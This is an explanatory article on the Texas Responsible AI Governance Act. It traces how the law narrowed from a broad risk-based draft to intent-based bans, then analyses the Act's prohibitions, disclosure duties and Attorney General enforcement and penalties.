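# The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act: Prohibited Practices and Attorney General Enforcement

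## From a broad risk law to a short list of bans, October 2024 to June 2025

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a state law on the development and use of artificial intelligence. The Texas Legislature passed it in 2025 as House Bill 149 (HB 149), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a few uses of AI, including inciting people to suicide, intentional discrimination and government social scoring. It also requires public agencies and health-care providers to tell people about certain uses of AI. The law applies to companies, individuals, and state and local government, though some of its bans apply only to government. The state Attorney General enforces it, and people harmed by an AI system cannot sue under it.

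Most of the bans depend on what a system's developer or deployer intended. The bill's first drafts would have held companies responsible for foreseeable discrimination regardless of intent, and the removal of that idea was the main change before the bill passed.

### Whom the Act covers

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in the final (enrolled) version that both chambers passed, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Outputs include content, decisions, predictions and recommendations. The definition applies regardless of how risky the system is.

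A developer is a person who develops an AI system that someone offers, sells, leases, gives or otherwise provides in Texas, and a deployer is a person who deploys one for use there. A consumer is a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, which excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. A governmental entity is any administrative unit of the state, or of a political subdivision such as a city or county, that exercises governmental functions. The term does not include hospital districts or public institutions of higher education.

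Section 551.002 applies the law to any person who promotes, advertises or conducts business in Texas, produces a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in Texas. A company with no office in the state is covered if Texans use its product. The law has no exemption for small firms.

### The 2024 draft and HB 1709

*Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (Texas Tribune, 2025) traced the law to meetings that Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker held with specialists in AI, technology and consumer advocacy. Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, had also championed the state's data privacy law. After the meetings, Parker produced a bill on the government's own use of AI, while Capriglione focused on the private sector.

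His October 2024 draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a contributing factor in one. These decisions included ones about employment, housing, insurance, health care, food, water and electricity. The draft required developers, distributors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact.

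Much of the rest supported that duty. A developer had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits, its training data and its discrimination risks. The deployer had to assign competent people to oversee the system's decisions. It also had to complete an impact assessment twice a year, and another within ninety days of any substantial modification. A deployer that learned a system had discriminated, or was likely to, had ten days to notify the authorities and the affected consumers. Small businesses, as the federal government defines them, were exempt.

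A separate subchapter banned some uses outright, often regardless of intent. It covered manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in harmful ways, and any system capable of inferring a person's emotions without express consent. It also covered any system capable of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Consumers could sue over violations, but only for declarations, injunctions and legal costs.

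Capriglione had already made some concessions by the time he filed the bill as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. The filed text, reproduced in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, dropped the right to sue and the ban on emotion recognition. It required impact assessments every year. A system now counted as high-risk only if it was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which meant, among other things, that it weighed more heavily than any other factor. HB 1709 also introduced the definition of consumer that survives in the Act. That definition excluded people acting in an employment context, even though the bill listed employment among its consequential decisions. The bill kept the ban on systems merely capable of producing unlawful sexual material, which, read literally, would have covered many general-purpose image generators.

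Little of this design was original to Texas. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covers AI used in decisions about education, employment, financial and government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, all of which appear in Capriglione's draft. The idea of sorting systems by risk came from the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems in its top tier, "unacceptable risk." The Texas bill used the same phrase in the heading to its bans. Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), an opinion piece, criticized the bill for the resemblance and predicted that it would impose the strictest state-level restrictions in the country.

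### The objections

In December 2024, before the bill had a number, a coalition of organisations wrote to state representatives opposing the draft. The letter appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* and on the site of Texas Policy Research (2024). The coalition objected to the draft's compliance costs, said it copied California and Colorado, and warned that it would be a poor model for other states or for Congress. By January, Fortune (2025) reported a "furious battle".

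The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected that a company could be liable under HB 1709 even if it could prove it meant no harm, and that the duty applied to AI models of any size or cost. Discrimination law has long recognised disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The filed bill no longer mentioned "impact", but it defined algorithmic discrimination by reference to existing state and federal law, so the objection about intent still held wherever that law covers unintended effects.

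The Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* raised a different objection, that Texas didn't need another law because federal statutes on credit and employment already apply to biased AI in lending and hiring. The two objections partly conflict. If existing law already covers unintended discrimination by employers, HB 1709 added less new liability there than its critics feared, and more of its burden came from the required documents and the duties on developers and distributors, who make no hiring decisions themselves. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, responded to concerns about the documents in its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics*, saying that developers and deployers already keep logs of the information in question, as firms in health care and finance do.

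HB 1709 never reached a House committee, and on 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed HB 149 under the same title. The new bill dropped the high-risk category, along with the duty of care, the developer reports and the impact assessments. TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) attributed the narrowing to pressure from the technology industry and free-market groups, and noted that the key elements now applied largely to government systems. HB 149 also removed the exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers, so it applied to more people than HB 1709 despite being narrower in scope.

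### How the bans changed between March and May

HB 149 kept changing after it was filed. The table shows each ban in the introduced text, the House-passed text, the Senate committee substitute and the enrolled Act.

| Subject | Introduced, March | House-passed, 23 April | Senate substitute, 21 May | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime | No system "intentionally developed or deployed" to incite it | No system built or used in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite it | Same | Same |
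| Deceptive trade practices | Ban on intentional use | None | None | None |
| Social scoring by government | Ban if the score leads to all three listed harms | Ban on classifying people with intent to assign a score, if any one listed harm results or may result | Same | Same, with "governmental entity" defined |
| Biometric identification by government | Ban if it would infringe or chill a legal right | Ban if the person has not consented and the gathering would infringe a legal right | Same | Same, with "governmental entity" defined |
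| Political viewpoint; constitutional rights | Ban on intentional viewpoint discrimination, with extra rules for online platforms | Ban on systems whose "sole intent" is to impair federal constitutional rights | Same | Same, plus a clause that the ban creates no new constitutional right |
| Discrimination | Intent required; disparate impact alone does not prove it | Same, with an exemption for insurers | Same, and banks that obey banking law comply automatically | Same as Senate |
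| Unlawful sexual images | "Sole intent" required | Same | Same | Same |
| Sexual chatbots that imitate a minor | None | Ban on intentionally developing or distributing a system "capable of" such text conversations | Ban on intentionally developing or distributing a system that "engages in" them | Same as Senate |

The bill's biggest shift towards requiring intent came when it was refiled in March as HB 149. HB 1709 would have banned any system capable of producing unlawful sexual images, whereas HB 149 applied only if the developer's sole purpose was to produce, help produce or distribute them. A developer with any second purpose can argue that the ban does not apply.

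Lawmakers dropped the deception ban in two steps. HB 1709 had a rule against subliminal and manipulative techniques. The introduced HB 149 replaced it with a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, as defined in the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. The Texas House committee substitute of 10 April removed that ban too. The practical effect may be small, because the DTPA still applies to businesses that use AI. The substitute also deleted a protection that is harder to replace, a consumer's right to appeal an AI decision that damaged their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights and to have the deployer explain it. It expressly ruled out private lawsuits as well.

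The committee narrowed the social scoring ban by adding an intent requirement, but broadened it by making any one of three harms sufficient. The introduced bill had required all three together, a test that few real programmes would have met.

The viewpoint clause first appeared in March and drew immediate criticism. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had more or less rejected such content-moderation rules already. NetChoice, a technology trade association, made the same objection in its testimony and added that the bill left "intent" unclear. The House addressed the first objection by replacing the clause with the constitutional-rights ban. Capriglione's floor amendments of 22 and 23 April, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists as adopted, account for the change. The enrolled Act still does not define intent, though nearly every prohibition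 relies on it.

The Senate Business and Commerce Committee replaced a definition of AI based on machine learning with the broader one now in force. It also removed the last remnant of the old capability test, which was in the clause on chatbots. Senator Charles Schwertner, the Senate sponsor, followed with three floor amendments on 23 May. The definition of "governmental entity" first appears in the text after those amendments.

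### Votes and signature

Business opposition had softened by the time of the House hearing on 26 March. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) lists the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation in favour and Americans for Prosperity against, while the trade group TechNet and the Texas Association of Business testified without taking a side. The committee unanimously approved its substitute version of the bill, according to TCJL, a Texas civil-justice group. The full House passed the bill on 23 April by 146 votes to 3, and the Senate passed its amended version on 23 May by 31 to 0. The House accepted the Senate's amendments on 30 May by 121 to 17.

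Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June 2025 with visible reservations. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws, with federal funds at stake for states that ignored it. In a message that precedes the Texas Legislature's final text, Abbott wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If federal law did end up barring state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. (Washington returned to the matter with an executive order in December 2025.)

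The main cut to the bill came before the moratorium surfaced. Capriglione told the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, that he had already done most of the work and filed the bill by then. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that the Legislature may have scaled the bill back partly to placate Congress, but that could explain at most some of the late changes in the Senate.

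### The case for the narrower law, and against it

Capriglione said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, whereas Texas targets harm from misuse. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he told the IAPP. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation told the Texas Tribune that the bill gave industry clear rules and protection from "a litigious hellscape". The libertarian magazine Reason, which had regarded the original bill as a blueprint for killing innovation, credited lawmakers with having "course-corrected".

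Some free-market critics wanted the bill narrowed further. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* repeated the group's advice to vote against the bill unless it was substantially amended, citing a larger regulatory state and the cost to taxpayers. The Tribune put that cost at $25 million and 20 new staff.

The more serious doubt is whether a law that requires intent covers the harms its supporters describe. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) justifies the bill by citing AI systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias" or make erroneous decisions, but the discrimination ban does not cover inadvertent bias. Capriglione told the IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied cover to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. But the enrolled discrimination ban exempts insurers already subject to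 insurance law on unfair discrimination, and it requires intent for everyone else. It is therefore unclear which prohibition those denials would breach.

Brown expected the Act to affect government agencies most, reasoning that every ban on private companies requires intent. Nearly all of them do, but a company also breaks the Act if it breaks CUBI, the state's existing biometric privacy law, and the clause linking the two laws has no wording about intent.

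Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked that the bill focused on real harms rather than what he called "hypothetical sci-fi scenarios", but he objected to the missing right to sue. He told the Tribune that such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments" unless citizens can bring cases themselves. Dunmoyer pointed instead to the planned online portal where Texans could send complaints to the Attorney General.

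## What the Act prohibits and what must be disclosed: the text signed in June 2025

The Act's duties and bans are in sections 552.051 to 552.057 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, part of the chapter now in force, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*. Section 552.051 requires disclosure, and the other six sections prohibit particular uses of AI. The intent required, if any, varies by section.

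| Section | Whom it binds | What it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.051(b) | Government agencies | Failing to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI | None stated |
| 552.051(f) | Health-care providers (private ones disputed) | Failing to tell patients about AI used in relation to their care | None stated |
| 552.052 | Any person | Developing or deploying AI to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | Intentional aim |
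| 552.053 | Governmental entities | Social scoring that leads, or may lead, to one of three harms | Intent to assign a score |
| 552.054(b) | Governmental entities | Identifying a person without consent, if the gathering infringes a legal right | Purpose of identifying a specific individual |
| 552.054(c) | Anyone who violates CUBI (private companies disputed) | Any violation of CUBI | None stated |
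| 552.055 | Any person | Developing or deploying AI to impair federal constitutional rights | Sole intent |
| 552.056 | Any person, with carve-outs for insurers and banks | Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Intent to discriminate |
| 552.057(1) | Any person | Developing or distributing AI to make or spread child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| 552.057(2) | Any person | Developing or distributing AI that holds sexual text chats while imitating a child | Intent |

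The chapter overrides local regulation of AI use, so cities and counties cannot add their own rules. Companies in the state's testing programme, which waives some other laws for them, must still obey all seven sections.

### Disclosure by government agencies

A government agency that offers an AI system intended to interact with consumers must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty applies even if this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language. It may not use a "dark pattern", which the state's privacy law defines as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. The agency may give the notice through a hyperlink to a separate web page. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) notes that the agency does not need the consumer's consent to continue.

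The disclosure duty has some large gaps. An agency that uses AI to sort benefit applications does not have to notify the applicants if the system does not interact with them. The duty also does not cover a chatbot for an agency's own staff or contractors, who are not "consumers" under the Act. The Act is less clear about which public bodies must comply. Norton Rose Fulbright assumes that hospital districts and public universities are exempt, but the Act excludes them only from its definition of "governmental entity", and the disclosure section uses "governmental agency", which the Act does not define.

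A funding clause near the end of the Texas Legislature's final text of the bill could matter more. It excuses a state agency from taking a required action in any fiscal year for which lawmakers have not specifically appropriated money for it. Giving notice is an action, so a state agency without that funding could argue that it need not give notice. Cities and counties do not seem to have the same excuse, since the clause mentions only state agencies.

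### Private health providers

When AI is "used in relation to health care service or treatment", subsection (f) requires the provider to give "the disclosure under Subsection (b)" to the patient or the patient's representative. The provider must do so by the date the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

Lawyers have read this in two ways. Subsection (b) binds only government agencies, so subsection (f) could be just a special timing rule for public clinics. Alston & Bird (2025) list disclosure among the obligations specific to government. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* (2025) and Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues' *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) also describe it as a duty of government agencies. None of them discusses subsection (f), however, so they offer little argument for this narrow reading.

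Norton Rose Fulbright thinks private providers must comply. WilmerHale's *Texas Enacts New AI Law* (2025) agrees, as do Crowell & Moring lawyers Ferraro and Saber (2025) in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*. Reed Smith (2025) called the wording "clunky" but predicted that Texas authorities would apply it to health organizations generally. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* and the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* both tell doctors that the duty applies to them.

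The wider reading is better because the text puts the duty on "the provider of the service or treatment" and does not limit it to public providers. The bill's history also supports this reading. The version the House passed mentioned health care only as a setting where an agency could put its notice in patient forms. The Senate replaced that option with a separate, mandatory duty, which the Senate Research Center described as a requirement on the provider.

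The Act is less clear about what a private provider must disclose. The required notice tells people that they are interacting with AI, but software that flags abnormalities on a scan never interacts with the patient. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expects such software to trigger the duty, whereas the Texas Medical Association describes the duty as applying where the patient "interacts with" an AI system. Spencer Fane, another law firm, asks whether the duty covers AI inside a vendor's diagnostic tool when the provider doesn't know it is there. Norton Rose Fulbright also suggests that a notice in the patient's initial forms may be enough, but the legislative history it cites describes an option that the Senate removed. These questions matter less for diagnosis because a separate Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, already requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to diagnose them.

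### Incitement and social scoring

Section 552.052 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm (including suicide), harm to another person or criminal activity. A violation does not require anyone to have acted on the encouragement. But if a chatbot urges a distressed user towards suicide, that alone does not put its developer in breach, because the state must also show that the developer intentionally aimed to encourage such harm.

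The Act requires self-harm to be physical but does not limit harm to another person in the same way. Norton Rose Fulbright infers that harm to others could include monetary harm, especially since the Act lists crime separately. Reed Smith raises the case of a health chatbot that recommends a treatment with known side effects. The intent requirement should protect the chatbot's developer, whose aim is the patient's recovery.

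The social scoring ban in section 552.053 applies only to governmental entities. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred ones, with the intent to assign a score or similar valuation. The score must also lead, or be capable of leading, to one of three results:

- unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the behaviour was observed
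- unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour
- infringement of a constitutional or other legal right.

The ban requires intent to score people, but not intent to harm them. A city that ranked residents by their unpaid parking fines and used the ranking to allocate public housing could breach it even if no official meant to harm anyone. The section would not cover a private landlord who did the same. WilmerHale compares the ban to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which covers prohibited practices.

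### Biometric identification and CUBI

Under section 552.054(b), a governmental entity may not develop or deploy AI to identify a specific individual without consent, whether it uses biometric data or gathers images and other media from the internet or another public source. The ban applies only if the gathering "would infringe on any right of the individual" under a constitution or another law, which makes it much weaker. An agency that matches scraped photographs to names without consent therefore complies with the subsection unless gathering them infringes such a right.

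The definition of biometric data leaves another gap. It includes fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans but excludes data generated from a photograph, a video or an audio recording. Facial recognition data will seldom qualify, because it usually comes from photographs or video. The definition appears both to include and to exclude voiceprints, since software normally makes them from recorded speech. Scraped photographs still come under the second half of the ban, which covers gathering from public sources. But a police force that ran facial recognition on its own camera footage could argue that it used neither biometric data nor a public source.

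Section 552.054(c) makes any violation of section 503.001, known as CUBI, a violation of the Act's biometric section as well. CUBI generally requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it captures their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. Those identifiers include records of face geometry, and CUBI's definition does not exclude data from photographs.

The more natural reading of the sentence is that a private company that breaks CUBI also breaks the Act, and that the state need not prove any intent beyond what CUBI requires. The enacted sentence does not limit who the violator may be, and it would have almost no effect if it applied only to government agencies, because they rarely capture biometric identifiers for commercial purposes. Alston & Bird nevertheless read it as applying only to agencies that violate CUBI. The House committee's *Bill Analysis* gives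 them some support, because it describes a CUBI violation as a violation of "this prohibition", meaning the one on government.

The Act also amended CUBI. Under the first change, a picture on the internet does not by itself show that the person in it agreed to biometric capture, unless that person made it public. A photograph uploaded by a friend therefore gives a company no consent, though one that the person posted may, according to both Alston & Bird and Goodwin's *With TRAIGA, Lone Star State Leans Into AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

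The second change exempts biometric identifiers involved in developing, training or offering AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual. Goodwin concludes that businesses may scrape the web for biometric training data without consent, but it quotes the earlier House wording, which based the exemption on the purpose of the training. The enacted wording bases it on how someone uses the system. The developer of a general vision model might therefore lose the exemption if a customer later used the model to identify people, but the Act does not settle this.

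A third change exempts AI developed or deployed for security or to prevent or investigate fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity". This exemption has no exception for identifying individuals, so a shop that used facial recognition to spot known thieves would have a good argument that CUBI does not apply. If a company captures identifiers for training and later uses them commercially in a way the exemptions don't cover, CUBI's penalties and its rules on possession and destruction apply again.

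### Constitutional rights and discrimination

Section 552.055 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent that it impair a person's rights under the US Constitution. The section probably has little effect on private companies, because most constitutional rights restrain only government, and it expressly creates no new ones. A public agency can usually point to another purpose, such as preventing crime, and one genuine second purpose means the intent was not "sole".

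Section 552.056 bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate against a protected class in violation of existing state or federal law. Discrimination need not be the sole intent. Protected classes include those based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent, but Norton Rose Fulbright notes that it can serve as evidence.

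Greenberg Traurig infers from the definition of "consumer" that employment uses fall outside the Act. That seems wrong for this section, which does not use the word "consumer" and has no exception for job applicants or employees.

The two industry carve-outs have different conditions. An insurer providing insurance services is exempt if it is subject to insurance statutes on unfair discrimination, unfair competition or deceptive practices, even if it has violated them. Developers whose AI it uses can share the exemption. A federally insured financial institution counts as compliant only if it obeys all federal and state banking laws. Read literally, this condition would remove the protection from a bank that broke an unrelated banking rule.

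### Sexual content

Section 552.057 contains two bans with different intent requirements. The first prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing, helping to produce or distributing child sexual abuse images or sexual deepfakes that violate the Texas Penal Code. An app that exists only to make fake nude pictures of real people would be the clearest target.

The second prohibits intentionally developing or distributing a system that engages in text conversations simulating or describing sexual conduct while it imitates a child under 18. Alston & Bird, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, and Ferraro and Saber all place this ban under the sole-intent rule too, but its text does not include the word "sole." A companion-app developer that deliberately included one such character therefore could not defend itself by pointing to a hundred harmless ones. The ban refers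 only to text, so a voice chatbot appears to fall outside it. Neither ban mentions deploying, which might help a company that only runs a system another firm built.

### The intent requirement in two hypothetical cases

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software was trained on past hires, most of them young, and it gives lower rankings to people with long careers, though nobody at the employer or the vendor intended that. Age is a protected characteristic, but a discriminatory effect alone cannot prove intent, so neither company has violated the Act. Rejected applicants would have to rely on existing employment law.

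Now suppose an audit reveals the pattern and the vendor keeps selling the software unchanged. Capriglione told the IAPP that much of the Act was meant to stop businesses from knowingly deploying harmful systems, and this vendor knows about the pattern. But the text requires intent to discriminate, and a vendor that tolerates a bias to keep its sales doesn't obviously intend it. The state could present the disparate impact together with the ignored audit and ask a court to infer intent, but it is uncertain whether the court would agree.

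The other case is a general image generator that some users use to make sexual deepfakes. Its developer sells it for design and advertising, so making deepfakes is not the developer's sole intent, and section 552.057(1) does not apply even if the developer knows about the misuse. The developer can also rely on the Act's separate defence for misuse by other people. The users may be committing crimes, since Texas law prohibits such images however people make them.

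The answer might change if the developer advertised the generator as a way to undress people in photographs. The tool's other uses would still rule out "sole intent" under section 552.057, but section 552.052 bans deploying AI in a manner that intentionally aims to encourage crime, even if that is not the only aim. An earlier House version directed courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when determining sole intent. Lawmakers dropped that instruction, but the Act does not bar courts from treating such material as ordinary evidence.

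### The argument over intent

The best argument for requiring intent is that a model picks up patterns its developer did not choose and often could not predict, and users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Without an intent requirement, a firm that tried hard to prevent harm could face the same liability as one that set out to cause it. A ban limited to deliberate conduct also gives companies the regulatory certainty that the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praised. Existing law also continues to apply, and Cruz Melendez and colleagues point out that many of the prohibited acts are illegal in Texas even without AI. It is therefore reasonable to reserve the Act's additional penalties for deliberate wrongdoing.

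The case against the intent standard is largely that intent is hard to prove. Companies seldom write down an unlawful purpose, and lawyers are advising them to document lawful ones. Ferraro and Saber recommend recording each system's intended purposes to "insulate against allegations" of intent. Norton Rose Fulbright gives similar advice, as do Cruz Melendez and colleagues. Such records may be honest, but the state will often have little evidence to contradict them. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove, and for a general-purpose system proving it may be impossible. Without a definition of intent, the standard is also less clear than supporters promise. The Texas Tribune reported before the bill passed that critics feared legal uncertainty unless lawmakers clarified some of the language.

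The objection is strongest for discrimination, since careless choices of data can bias software without any malice. Limiting the ban to intentional bias was a policy choice. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* contrasts the Texas standard with Colorado's and notes that the White House also disfavours liability for disparate impact.

Section 551.003 complicates both sides' arguments. It requires courts to construe the Act broadly to promote its purposes, one of which is protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI. Foreseeability was the standard in the bill's first drafts, and it fits poorly with bans that depend on intent. A court could use the statement of purpose to broaden terms the Act leaves undefined, such as "harm" and "encourage", though it could hardly use it to delete the words "with the intent" from a prohibition. Norton Rose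 Fulbright advises companies to prepare for broader readings of the undefined terms.

Companies can cite section 552.002 in their defense, under which the chapter may not be construed to impose a requirement that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of any person". Read literally, this would cancel every ban, since each one restricts somebody's freedom. Courts will therefore have to find a narrower meaning. Robert Brown, a Latham & Watkins lawyer, told the IAPP that nobody yet knew how the Attorney General would interpret the Act, but the office "has not been shy" about bringing cases over AI.

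## How the Attorney General can enforce the Act: complaint, notice, cure and penalty

Only the Attorney General can sue someone for breaking the Act. Sections 552.101 to 552.106 set out the procedure. After a consumer complains online, the office may demand information from the person named in the complaint. If the office concludes that someone has broken the Act, it must send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. Anyone who fixes the violation in that time avoids the lawsuit.

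### The online complaint

Section 552.102 requires the Attorney General to run a web page where consumers can submit complaints. If the office receives a complaint "through the online mechanism", section 552.103 allows it to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The office cannot issue a demand under this section based only on a news report or a whistleblower's letter.

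The bans took effect on 1 January 2026, but the Texas Legislature's final text gave the office until 1 September 2026 to post the complaint page. Unless it posted the page early, the office could not issue demands under the Act for the first eight months. It could still send notices of violation, because section 552.104 requires only that the Attorney General "determines" that someone broke the law. The office can also use its older powers under the DTPA, as reproduced in Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), to demand documents without a complaint whenever it believes that someone may hold material relevant to an investigation.

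A lack of funding could further delay the complaint page. Section 9, the funding clause that may excuse state agencies from giving AI notices, could also excuse the Attorney General's office from building the page if lawmakers appropriated no money for it. An agency that relies on this clause must say so in its next budget request and estimate the cost. The bill appropriated nothing, according to the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (McGinty, 2025). The Attorney General's office had estimated it would need 12 more staff, four of them lawyers, and about $4.1 million in one-off technology spending, including the complaint page.

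The complaint page is also open only to consumers, which excludes people acting in an employment context. A job applicant who suspects deliberate discrimination through a screening tool may therefore be unable to file the complaint that would allow the attorney general to issue a demand, even though the discrimination ban covers hiring.

### The investigative demand

A single complaint is enough for the Attorney General to issue a civil investigative demand. Ferraro and Saber point out that the office need not first establish reasonable suspicion or probable cause. HB 1709 would have required "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the law, but not a complaint. The Act therefore makes a demand easier to issue, but only after somebody complains.

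The office may ask for eight kinds of information:

- the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data used to program or train it
- the categories of data it takes as inputs
- its outputs
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- monitoring and user safeguards after deployment
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

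A "high-level" description of the purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring is enough. The House had deleted that limit, but the final version restored it. The last item on the list matters most for the bans that require intent, because a general description of a system seldom reveals what its developer intended. Internal emails and design documents might, but the office would have to justify requesting them as reasonably necessary.

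The list covers requests to "the person reported" in the complaint. If a consumer names only the company that used a system, the attorney general may need a second complaint before it can question the vendor.

Demands must follow the procedure for antitrust investigations in section 15.10 of the same code. A demand must describe the conduct under investigation, identify the statutes involved and tell the recipient about the right to object. It can seek only material that would be discoverable in a Texas lawsuit. The recipient has at most 20 days to ask a district court to narrow the demand or set it aside. The court presumes that the Attorney General acted in good faith unless there is evidence otherwise.

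The antitrust procedure also limits how the office can use the material. The office may use it in court and share it with other state and federal officials, but those officials may not use it for criminal law enforcement. That could matter for the ban on systems built to make child sexual abuse images, because a prosecutor might want the same evidence.

Two other parts of section 15.10 are harder to apply to AI cases. One prevents the office from demanding documents from a sole proprietorship or partnership with annual gross income of $5 million or less. If that rule also applies to AI cases, it is the closest thing the Act has to a small-business exemption, though it does not cover corporations or written questions. The other makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, to hide, destroy or falsify documents to evade a demand. But the offence applies to a demand "issued under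 this section", and a defendant could argue that a demand under the AI law is issued under a different section.

### Notice and the 60-day cure period

Once the Attorney General decides that a person has violated the Act, the office must notify that person in writing and identify the provisions involved. The Act does not require the notice to describe the evidence. The office may not sue until the 60th day after giving notice. HB 1709 would have set this period at 30 days.

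The 60-day waiting period has no exception for emergencies. It applies to any "action", which under the Act includes a request for an injunction. If a developer deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide, the Attorney General would need another law to have a court shut it down during that period.

To prevent a lawsuit, the recipient must cure the violation before the 60th day and give the Attorney General a written statement. The statement must say that the recipient has cured the alleged violation, provided documents showing how, and made any changes to internal policies needed to prevent another violation. The Act does not say who decides whether a cure has worked, so a disagreement would presumably go to court.

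To cure a violation, a company does not have to compensate anyone the system harmed or notify the person who complained. The version of the bill that the Texas House passed required the company's statement to confirm that it had notified the advisory council and, where technically feasible, the complainant. The Senate committee's substitute, which the Senate Research Center analysed in May 2025, did not include this requirement.

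The Act also doesn't limit how often a company can use the cure period. A company that cures a violation and later commits a similar one seems entitled to a new notice and another 60 days. But it could owe a penalty for breaching its earlier statement.

### Penalties

If the violation is not cured, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, an injunction against further violations, and the state's legal and investigative costs. The penalty amounts changed considerably between drafts of the bill.

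| Version | Lower tier, per violation | Upper tier, per violation | Daily tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 draft | $5,000 to $10,000, except for banned uses | $40,000 to $100,000 for uncured banned uses and uncurable violations | $1,000 to $20,000 |
| HB 1709, December 2024 | $50,000 to $100,000, except for banned uses | $80,000 to $200,000 for uncured banned uses and uncurable violations | $2,000 to $40,000 |
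| The Act | $10,000 to $12,000 for curable violations and breached cure statements | $80,000 to $200,000 for uncurable violations | $2,000 to $40,000 |

The main reduction in penalties was for banned uses. Under HB 1709, a company that ignored a notice about a banned use would have faced a penalty of at least $80,000 per violation. Under the Act, it faces $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable. For a large company, the daily penalty is a more serious threat than the penalty per violation.

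Suppose a company leaves one curable violation uncured and a court imposes the daily penalty for 30 days. If the daily penalty is added to the penalty for the violation itself, the minimum is $10,000 plus 30 times $2,000, or $70,000. The maximum is $12,000 plus 30 times $40,000, or $1,212,000.

The Act does not say whether a court can combine the penalty tiers. The "and" joining them suggests that it can, but the word may only complete a list of three kinds of violation. If a continued violation belongs only in the daily tier, the range in the example falls slightly, to between $60,000 and $1.2 million.

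The start date of the daily penalty is also unclear. In HB 1709 and the March 2025 version of HB 149, the penalty applied to someone "found in violation" who then continued, so the count would probably have begun after a finding. The Act dropped those words. If the 30 days in the example came after the cure period, counting from the notice instead would make 90 days and raise the penalty range to between $190,000 and $3,612,000.

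The Act does not define what counts as a single violation. Most of the bans prohibit developing or deploying a system, which suggests one violation per system, but the disclosure rule requires a notice to "each consumer", so every missed notice could count separately. In Capriglione's example of 5,000 wrongful insurance denials, the minimum penalty would be $50 million if each denial counted separately and $10,000 if they counted as one violation.

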